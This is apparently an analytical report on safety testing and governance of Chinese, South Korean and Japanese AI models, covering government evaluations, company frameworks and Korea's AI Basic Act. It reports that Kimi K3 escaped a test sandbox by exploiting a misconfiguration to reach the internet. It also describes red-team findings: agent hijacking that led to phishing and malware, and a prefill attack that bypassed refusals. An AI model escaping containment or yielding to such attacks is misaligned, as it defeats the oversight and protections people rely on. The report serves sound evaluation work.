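The worst results concerned safeguards. CAISI sent R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak attached. The model responded to 94%, compared with 8% for the American reference models. When CAISI tried to hijack agents in a simulated environment, those built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on frontier American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

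DeepSeek's verdict of "moderate" and CAISI's 94% could both be right. DeepSeek compared R1 with an American model from May 2024, while CAISI compared a later version with models up to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before. DeepSeek also admitted that jailbreaks work on R1, so the two disagree about whether that is acceptable in a model released to the public.

CAISI tested DeepSeek again in April 2026, evaluating V4 Pro's capability and cost. It did not test refusals or hijacking, so the 94% figure does not describe V4.

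CAISI (2026) found V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American models. V4 came close to them on well-known public benchmarks but did much worse on tests that DeepSeek's report had not included.

| Benchmark | In DeepSeek's report? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
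| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hard hacking puzzles | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Such a gap can arise because developers choose which benchmarks to report and because questions from public benchmarks can leak into training data. PortBench is private and the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used is mostly private, so both are harder to prepare for. The hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles and used statistics to estimate its results on the rest.

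To turn such scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Software then finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI drew trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models and measured the time between them.

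The eight-month gap depends partly on how CAISI weights its tests. It gives five fields equal weight, so one poor result in abstract puzzles or hacking can count for as much as three good ones in mathematics, where V4 scored at least 96% on every test. V4 would be much closer to the leaders for a user who needs a mathematics tutor, while someone worried about cyberattacks should care more about the gap in hacking than the average.

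### Kimi K3 and the joint British-American test

Before 2026, the American government's published work on Moonshot's models mainly covered capability and censorship. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

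CAISI also checked how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, the same as R1-0528's, and 7% in English. The model was hardly censored in Spanish or Arabic. Someone who tries the model only in English will therefore miss most of its political training.

Moonshot made K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, on 23 July, which is unusually early for an outside test of a Chinese model. However, the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the testing, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests.

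The first was ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine on which CAISI had already tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The second, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The evaluators gave the model access to the network and up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

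| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model ran its own code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Furthest step in the simulated attack, on average, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The decimal figures and the American ExploitBench average come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome on ExploitBench because it lets the attacker take over the target.

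K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable closed models had done so in six and seven. TechInformed says the attack moves from scouting and stealing passwords to reverse engineering, a supply-chain compromise and finally data theft. It adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. An average of 17 steps out of 32 is therefore less than half the work.

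One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts had no consequences in the simulation, because nobody was defending the network and noisy commands carried no penalty. A real attacker would risk discovery each time. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody tells it to and gives it a way in, which seems fair.

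K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment did not compare safeguards across models, so it does not establish that American models are better protected. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' maximum capability. Those safeguards are on in the public versions, so a criminal using a public version would get less than the 76.2% suggests, while anyone with K3's weights gets everything K3 can do. The assessment does not show which of the two would be more useful to that criminal.

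Moonshot later published the model's weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The model's custom licence does more to protect Moonshot's revenue and brand than to protect people from hackers. It requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and larger products to display the model's name.

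K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks, and The Decoder suggests that the reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of that work. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit others, such as Moonshot putting less effort into exploit training. With its next model, Moonshot found plenty of cyber material in its own training data, which makes distillation seem less necessary as an explanation.

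### An escape and a slow reply

In early August, researchers at Frontier Security revealed that K3 had escaped a British cybersecurity test environment. The model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet, which the testers had meant to block, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Nobody reported any harm. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* adds the researchers' warning that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, and notes that Moonshot did not immediately comment. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported similar incidents, so this one is stronger evidence of a general problem with capable agents and careless test set-ups than of a problem specific to Moonshot.

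Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, found in July that it could jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian article based on the BBC's report, Mindgard reported this to Moonshot by email on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked the company for comment.

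Mindgard said the jailbroken models discussed subjects such as biological weapons and assassination, but it did not show that the advice would work. The firm sells this kind of testing and gains from the publicity. Moonshot did not dispute the finding, and told the BBC that it welcomed outside contributions and was discussing the results. It also said that its model generally had "a high refusal rate" for such requests in internal evaluations, but gave no figure.

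### Less hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wants to avoid publishing weights that would push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" further.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* attributes the model's hacking ability to two parts of its training. The data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and final tuning, included cyber-related text, and the environments where the model learns by trial and error included vulnerability research tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

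To measure the effect of the removals, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without them. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, called xdev-bench-hard in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the problems and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro was still better at this than its predecessor. No outsider has verified these figures.

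Tse and colleagues recommended this kind of filtering for open-weight models in their companion framework the following month, because it is harder to undo than safeguards added after training. The comparison with an unfiltered version is also better evidence than Z.ai gave for its "hardening" of GLM-5.3, for which it published no before-and-after result. A determined attacker could still train K3.1 Pro on hacking material, and the model's strong general coding skills would help.

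Moonshot's stated aim is close to a threshold. It describes the kind of model the company does not want to release, but not how the company measures the frontier or what it will do with a model that crosses it. The limit is also relative to other companies' models. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains less capable at hacking than the best closed models, and the limit rises each time an American company releases a more capable one. A later Moonshot model could therefore be far more dangerous than K3.1 Pro and still be within the limit.

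The government may have influenced the timing. A week earlier, China had proposed its ban on exporting AI that generates malware. A company about to release its weights worldwide had an obvious reason to show that it was taking care, though that motive doesn't make the filtering any less real.

Moonshot released the weights in early November, as promised. Within days, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, K3.1 Pro complied 0.3% of the time. When they also wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

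The trick works because a language model continues whatever text it is given, so if its answer already appears to have begun by cooperating, it will most likely keep cooperating. A hosted service can prevent customers from writing the model's side of the conversation, but nobody can impose that rule on people who run the weights on their own computers.

Moonshot's claim of a high refusal rate is probably true, but it matters very little for this threat because refusals stop only people who don't look for a way around them. Filtering is more promising because it limits what the model can provide even when it complies, but Moonshot's reported filtering covered only cyber data. FAR.AI's attack worked in every area FAR.AI tested, including biology and chemistry.

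In a smaller study, Agarwal (2026) of Anzen Research audited K3 for honesty, jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge and other properties, once on Moonshot's own service with reasoning and the provider's filter on, and once on a third party's copy of the weights with both off. The results differed so much that he considers single scores too unstable for policy use. His design can't show whether the filter, the reasoning or the host made the difference, because all three changed together. Even so, a safety score for Kimi means little without a description of how the tester ran the model.

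### Alibaba's safety filter

Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful, for other companies to use. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, describes two kinds, each in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The generative kind reads a complete request or answer, then gives a verdict, names the category of harm and, for answers, reports whether the model refused. The streaming kind checks an answer token by token as the model writes it, so a service can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

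Both kinds of classifier use the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". The third label is useful when acceptability depends on the setting. A question about how lock-picking works, for example, might be fine on a locksmiths' forum but unwelcome in an app for children. An operator can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets them through.

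Alibaba says in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that the generative version achieved the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. The results are F1 scores, which fall when a classifier misses harmful items or raises false alarms. For the Chinese benchmarks, Alibaba averaged the better mode's score on each test, which makes those averages too flattering. A company that installs the filter has to choose a mode before it knows what users will ask, so it should expect somewhat worse performance.

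*SalamahBench* used the largest generative version of the tool, which is a small sign that outsiders find it useful. The tool protects only services whose operators install it, and someone who downloads a Qwen model to write malware will leave it out. Alibaba can publish a good classifier and still release models that help with attacks, and CAICT's coding tests suggest that it did.

Alibaba has also published a detailed account of how it trains agents. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent model, and the three linked systems behind it. One runs the reinforcement learning. Another, ROCK, creates sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where the agent can run commands during training. The third manages what the agent sees during a task. Sandboxes have become a safety concern, as K3's escape through a misconfigured one illustrates, and a company that publishes how it builds them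 lets others look for weaknesses.

CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, has covered Qwen less than Kimi in its published comparisons of the two. It included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B alongside Kimi K2 Thinking in its censorship chart but left Qwen out of its capabilities table.

### ByteDance's new department

In August 2026 ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot competes with these companies' products, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode, relaying a Chinese report, places it on the same level as Seed, Flow and Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of its reported work is still finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. Such work can serve safety, as Moonshot's filtering shows, but the description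 mentions no tests for dangerous capabilities and no power to delay a model, so it offers little evidence so far of how ByteDance decides what to release.

### Are the American tests partisan?

Much of the evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot comes from CAISI, an agency of the US government, which openly treats Chinese AI as a rival. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to look for "malign foreign influence" in them.

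The politics do show in what CAISI measures and how it presents the results. Its censorship score counts agreement with one government's talking points. Its 2025 headline that DeepSeek's models cost more rested on a comparison with a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average. In 2026 CAISI wrote that, going by DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's text made a more modest claim, that V4 was roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI's and DeepSeek's assessments of V4 do differ, but by less than CAISI's summary suggests.

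The measurements themselves are more credible. CAISI fixed its overall set of benchmarks before it saw V4's results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it hadn't accidentally impaired the model's performance. It also published findings favorable to DeepSeek, including that V4 cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI likewise acknowledged where Z.ai's model did well.

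UK AISI shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 assessment, which makes it a little more independent, though Britain is a close American ally. The Decoder reports that an earlier analysis by the British institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. That range overlaps with DeepSeek's own estimate and falls just short of CAISI's eight months. The estimates use different measures, so they shouldn't be expected to match, but all of them place the Chinese models behind.

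Z.ai's launch table for GLM-5.3 lists ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, the same figures attributed to the British and American institutes three weeks earlier. Independent runs of an AI agent rarely match to a decimal place, so the tables probably share a source. If so, they count as one measurement.

Groups with no stake in Washington's policy have also reported the most important safety finding about these models, that their refusals fail under attack. FAR.AI and Mindgard both found this weakness in Kimi models, and CAICT, which is affiliated with the Chinese government, found it in Chinese coding models. DeepSeek said in *Nature* that its model could be jailbroken.

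These other tests don't support the idea that the weakness is specifically Chinese. Nvidia's open model also did very badly in Gray Swan's prompt injection test. CAISI mostly compared Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones, which mixes the effects of nationality and openness. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, was one of the four reference models in 2025, and a comparison with it alone would be fairer. Its weights and R1-0528's are both public, so any competent laboratory could run that comparison without asking either government.

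## South Korea: Naver, Samsung and the AI Basic Act

Naver and Samsung Electronics signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and each has since published a document that it calls an AI safety framework. South Korea's general AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets safety duties for the largest models. In its formal commitments and laws, the country looks much more like the United States and Europe than like China.

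### Naver's first framework

Naver runs a large search engine and trains the HyperCLOVA X models. In its framework, Naver (2024) named two severe risks. It defined the first, loss of control, as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

Naver addressed loss of control by setting a review schedule. It divided AI into "hyper-scale" systems, frontier systems (the most capable that exist now or will within a few years) and future systems. It planned to review frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold, using computing power as a rough indicator of performance. It set no regular review for hyper-scale systems and postponed a decision on future ones. In a blog post that August, Naver described HyperCLOVA X as both a frontier model and a hyper-scale one, so the quarterly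 review should have applied to it.

The sixfold trigger would seldom matter, because it comes before the quarterly review only if performance rises sixfold in under three months, a rate of about 1,300-fold a year. It would mostly apply when a company replaces a small model with a much bigger one.

A bigger weakness is that Naver gave dates for the reviews without explaining what reviewers should test or what result should worry them.

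For misuse, Naver used a table that combines a system's purpose with its need for safeguards.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Withhold until Naver adds safeguards |
| Special purpose | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

Suppose Naver trains a version of HyperCLOVA X to design molecules for drug companies. The model belongs in the special-purpose row, because Naver's announcement of the framework gives developing biochemical materials as an example of a specific task. Staff from several teams then estimate how likely the model is to cause harm at each stage of its life. If it only predicts whether a compound will dissolve in water, they would probably rate the need for safeguards as low, and Naver would open it to verified drug researchers. If it also proposes ways to make a nerve agent, the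 need for safeguards is high and Naver should not release it.

Naver could later change that decision. It could remove or block the dangerous ability, assess the model again, and release it to the verified researchers if the measures had worked.

The outcome changes if Naver gives the same chemistry training to its public chatbot. Because a chatbot is general-purpose, the strictest outcome in the table is a delay while Naver restricts the chemistry. Both products contain the same dangerous knowledge, but which row applies depends on how Naver describes the product. Naver also didn't define a "high" need for safeguards. A risk management working group decides which cases to send to the board, which makes the final decision.

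### The 2026 revision

On 7 July 2026 Naver replaced its 2024 document with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* and began calling the earlier one a "Beta". The new version concerns services, such as search summaries and shopping agents, which may combine several models from Naver and other companies.

Naver now sorts risks into nine categories, which combine three groups (users, the wider public and the "AI service ecosystem") with three kinds of harm (danger to life and physical safety, economic loss, and unjust discrimination). A new table sets the precautions. A service in a "special domain" (an area that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact) needs an impact assessment before launch if it could have a large effect on people. Most other services need safety measures planned in advance. For a narrow service with little impact, Naver sets basic measures and fixes problems after launch.

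Under this table, the molecule designer would get an impact assessment if it counted as high-impact healthcare AI. Otherwise it would probably get safety measures suited to its use. Nothing in the table requires Naver to withhold it. Naver says it uses safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, so a service could presumably fail, but the document doesn't give the standards or the consequences of failing.

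The new version also leaves out loss of control, the quarterly reviews, the sixfold trigger and biochemical weapons. Naver explained at some length why it now concentrates on services, but not why it dropped loss of control, although the Seoul commitments call for published reasons. The omission is odd because Naver notes in the same document that AI agents increasingly reason and act for themselves.

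The change does have advantages. A company that builds services on other developers' models can't control how those models are trained, and a shopping agent is more likely to mislead a customer than to disempower humanity. Naver has also put more staff and procedure behind the new version, though the board still has the final say. It set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver applied its new review process to a search product called AI Tab from design to launch.

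### Samsung and the other Seoul pledge

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung checks the quality and privacy of training data, then tests each model on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. A red team attacks the model in an isolated environment and reports its findings to the developers, who can retrain the model or choose a safer one. The evaluators plan a second assessment to check the fix.

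This is a reasonable way to test phone software, but Samsung names no severe risks, sets no thresholds, and states no conditions for withholding a model. METR left the document out of its count of frameworks.

Samsung may have had a different promise in mind. On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, the company presents the framework as fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", a looser promise that companies made the day after the Seoul commitments. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*, the pledge's signatories promised to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content. The signatories included Naver, Samsung, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research.

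Samsung also signed the stricter commitments but does not mention them on its page. It could argue that the commitments cover only frontier models and that a model small enough to run on a phone isn't one.

Both companies also have ethics principles, which Naver adopted in 2021. Samsung's are fairness, transparency and accountability, and it supports them with compulsory staff training, checklists for biased data, and a governance council that takes important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Such principles describe what a company values, but an employee with an alarming test result couldn't use them to decide whether to stop a launch. A safety framework is meant to guide that decision. Naver's 2024 table provided rough guidance. Naver's 2026 version and Samsung's framework describe procedures in more detail than principles would, but neither identifies a result that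 would stop a release.

### Kakao and the national-model contest

Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, has published more test results than plans. In May 2025 it released three guardrail models that other companies can use to check the safety of AI services, according to Financial News' *Kakao Unveils 'Kanana Safeguard' for AI Safety Verification* (2025).

In August 2026, Kakao published safety scores for two small open-weight Kanana-2 models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. It tested them on AssurAI, a Korean-language benchmark with 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, and had another AI model grade the answers. Both models scored 0.70, ahead of similarly sized models from Google (0.68 and 0.66) and Alibaba (0.58 and 0.62). The figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

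Kakao helped design AssurAI and ran the comparison itself, so its narrow lead over Google is not very persuasive. It published the results three weeks after releasing the models. The company says it will extend pre-release safety checks to all the models it makes public. Kakao's five broad categories for this test included crime, violence and sexual content, and the published scores don't measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

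The telecoms company KT has also published a test, built with Korea University, of 14,135 questions that combine text and images. Some cover local issues such as housing-deposit fraud and the disputed Dokdo islands. Asia Today's *KT, 한국사회에 맞는 AI 안정성 평가 기준 개발* reports that the researchers tried the test on 12 models, including Naver's. Tests like this catch harms that an English-language benchmark would miss, but they too focus on a model's answers.

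Some evidence about LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage comes from a government contest to build "sovereign" foundation models, which contestants must train from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver's cloud subsidiary because its model's weights did not meet the originality requirement, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026).

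In the second round, that August, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgment for 35 and user ratings for 25. iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026) reports that 25 of the benchmark points were for a general capability index and 15 for tests by a government agency. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and the start-up Motif was eliminated.

Motif scored highest on the capability index, at 47, and LG lowest, at 31. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다* reports that the experts praised how LG manages AI risks, and that its model ranked ninth in the world at avoiding hallucinations. Risk management may therefore have helped LG survive, but OhmyNews gives no separate safety score that would show how much. SK Telecom won praise for mathematics and for uses in defence and manufacturing, and Upstage for handling long documents and for running on a web portal. The contest's published results don't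 show whether SK Telecom's model received the particularly careful safety testing that a model used in defence deserves.

### Who has to follow the AI Basic Act

The Act covers high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency about generated content. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called it the first national law to impose safety duties on frontier AI. The European Union had applied duties to general-purpose models since August 2025, so the claim holds only if EU law is not counted as national law.

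The frontier duties are in Article 32. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, set out their scope in its August 2026 comments to the ministry. A system falls under Article 32 only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its developers used at least 10^26 computing operations in total to train it;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
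- it risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science minister.

In 2026 the ministry drafted more detailed rules that would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat.

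The draft would also apply to a company that brings someone else's model under Article 32 by substantially changing it. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a Korean company trains it further with another 0.6 × 10^25, bringing the total just over the threshold. If the change counts as substantial and the other two conditions hold, the Korean company would take on all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training, which it had no part in. The original developer would have none. BSA objects to this, with good reason, and points out that the draft doesn't define a substantial change.

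BSA also considers the deadlines too short. California allows 15 days for a first report, but also requires one within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. BSA adds that Korean fundamental rights include equality, privacy and property, so companies can't easily tell which errors they must report. It warns that some companies might look for fewer risks to have less to report. BSA's members would benefit from looser rules, but the warning is plausible.

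Enforcement will be light at first. The US International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least one year for most investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The threshold may also change, because a working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is expected to consider whether computing power is still a suitable test.

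Probably no Korean model has reached the threshold of 10^26 operations yet. In the first half of 2026, the government provided about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the sovereign-model contest. Each has a peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. If one team used all of them for six months at 40% of that speed, it could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or a ninth of the threshold. With the 1,000 chips planned for the second half of the year, reaching the threshold would take about three and a half years. This is only a rough estimate, because lower-precision arithmetic could shorten the time and the larger companies may have many more chips of their own.

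For now, Korean developers are more likely to face the duties on high-impact AI, which depend on where a system is used. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says operators must prepare a plan to protect users, arrange human oversight and document their safety measures. They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights. These rules could cover a modest model that helps a hospital make decisions but might not cover a much more powerful general chatbot.

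### What the Korean AI Safety Institute has tested

The state-run Korea AI Safety Institute covers some of the severe risks that the companies leave out. Its *AI Safety Assessment* page lists risks that need national attention, such as chemical and biological weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves without permission. But at the institute's launch, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner that would help Korean companies reduce risks to their global competitiveness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

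Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for offensive hacking, but none before release. It also reports that South Korea has no legal channel for the institute to receive an unreleased model, and that the ministry did not say whether it would create one. In the United States, five leading companies take part in CAISI's pre-release testing.

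By then the institute had published only one evaluation, of Kakao's Kanana, and no results for any of the sovereign models. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana Essence 1.5 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. Both rival models were well over a year old by then, which made them easy to beat.

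The ministry told Money Today that government bodies worldwide rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. That understates CAISI's published work on Chinese models. The Korean institute may have found serious problems in the other 41 models and told the companies privately, but customers and outside researchers can't learn from unpublished results.

### Did Naver copy Western frameworks?

Naver borrowed at least part of its first framework from Google DeepMind, which had published its own first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning, and Naver's framework contained the same two numbers. The sixfold trigger is hard to explain as a coincidence, especially since it would have had so little effect on Naver, although another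 company could have arrived at a quarterly review independently.

The timing also suggests that the summit was a reason for the framework. Naver had attended the first AI safety summit in 2023, and it announced its framework in June 2024, the month after it signed the Seoul commitments. Lee places the unveiling at the Seoul summit itself. Naver also included no test results and didn't say what it was testing for. It probably would have done at least one of these if it had written the framework only because its own models were becoming dangerous.

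Other parts look like Naver's own work. The release table is based on a product's purpose, whereas Google's framework is based on what a model can do. Naver also promised to evaluate models with Korean data and in a Korean social setting, and it had already helped build Korean-language datasets on bias and sensitive questions.

Naver's 2026 revision is the strongest evidence that the summit mattered. AI had become much more capable since 2024, so a company that took loss of control seriously then had more reason to worry about it by 2026. Naver instead dropped loss of control and organised its new table partly around high-impact AI, the category in Korean law that its services are most likely to fall into. Leading American companies also retreated from their promises over the same period.

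Alternatively, Naver's risks may have changed. It now combines its own models with other companies' models, and it may have concluded that HyperCLOVA X was too far behind the leading models to threaten human control. Records of the quarterly reviews would help settle the question. Naver had a defensible reason to drop the reviews if it carried them out and found nothing alarming, but if it never did them, it had set the timetable mostly for the summit.

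## Japan: company reports under the Hiroshima Process

Large Japanese AI companies describe their safety work mainly by answering an international questionnaire. The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 while it chaired the G7. None of these companies was among the first signatories of the Seoul commitments, and Japan's AI law, unlike South Korea's, sets no safety duties for the largest models.

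### The code and the questionnaire

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance that G7 leaders agreed on in October 2023. It consists of eleven actions and asks developers to consider risks including biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework to monitor how companies apply the code. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 39 questions in seven areas, including risk evaluation, security, benefits to society and the labelling of AI content. NEC and NTT helped shape the framework, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

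The open-ended questions cover how a company classifies risks, how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, and how it shares information about incidents. None covers what level of danger would make the company withhold a model, and none mentions weapons or self-copying models. A company can therefore complete the form without discussing the worst risks in the code of conduct.

The OECD publishes companies' answers in full and "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Companies attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In mid-2026, a simplified version opened the process to companies that only deploy AI. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part.

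Nine of the 25 reports from 2025 came from Japan, more than from any other country. Of the 35 reports for 2026 that the OECD had listed by 19 November, ten came from France and eight from Japan. France chaired the G7 that year, so participation seems to depend partly on which government is recruiting companies. The framework calls for a new report every year. NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI and Rakuten filed again in 2026, but the list has no new report from SoftBank or Preferred Networks.

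### What the companies reported

The comparison below uses the 2025 answers of NTT, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, each published under the title *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. The companies that filed again may have since changed their practices.

| Company | How it classifies risk | Red-teaming | Outside testing or advice | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
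| NTT | Three levels, by use | For language models that the public uses | Third parties do this red-teaming | Plans to share cases within the group |
| SoftBank | Four levels, by use and scale | Manual attacks and automated benchmarks | Outside experts on its ethics committee | None so far; would announce a significant one |
| NEC | By data flows and business process | Vulnerability scans and simulated break-ins | Outside security assessments for generative AI | Tells customers, not the public |
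| Fujitsu | Mainly ethical bias and security flaws | Automated scanner and simulated attacks | Draws on AI Safety Institute expertise | Staff must report them internally |
| Preferred Networks | By published guidelines | "Considering" it for language models | An outside organisation would do the red-teaming | None so far; would tell customers |

None of the five companies gave a capability threshold when asked how it classifies risks. SoftBank came closest to stating a condition for withholding a product. It reported that it does not release a service that fails its quality standards. It did not publish those standards, and its report describes tests for harmful output, bias and privacy, so an outsider can't tell whether dangerous knowledge would count as a failure.

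"Red-teaming" also means different things in different reports. NEC used the term for security checks, such as simulated break-ins, and rated the flaws it found with CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. These checks can show whether an attacker could get into NEC's system, but not whether NEC's model would help someone attack another company. NEC also counts testing by a specialist team outside the project but within the NEC group as "independent external testing."

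Fujitsu and Ben-Gurion University in Israel developed a scanner that covers more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities in generative AI. A second tool blocks attacks and checks for harmful answers. This description is more specific than most of the others, but the number of vulnerabilities covered is a poor measure of how many attacks succeeded, and Fujitsu's answer on testing included no results.
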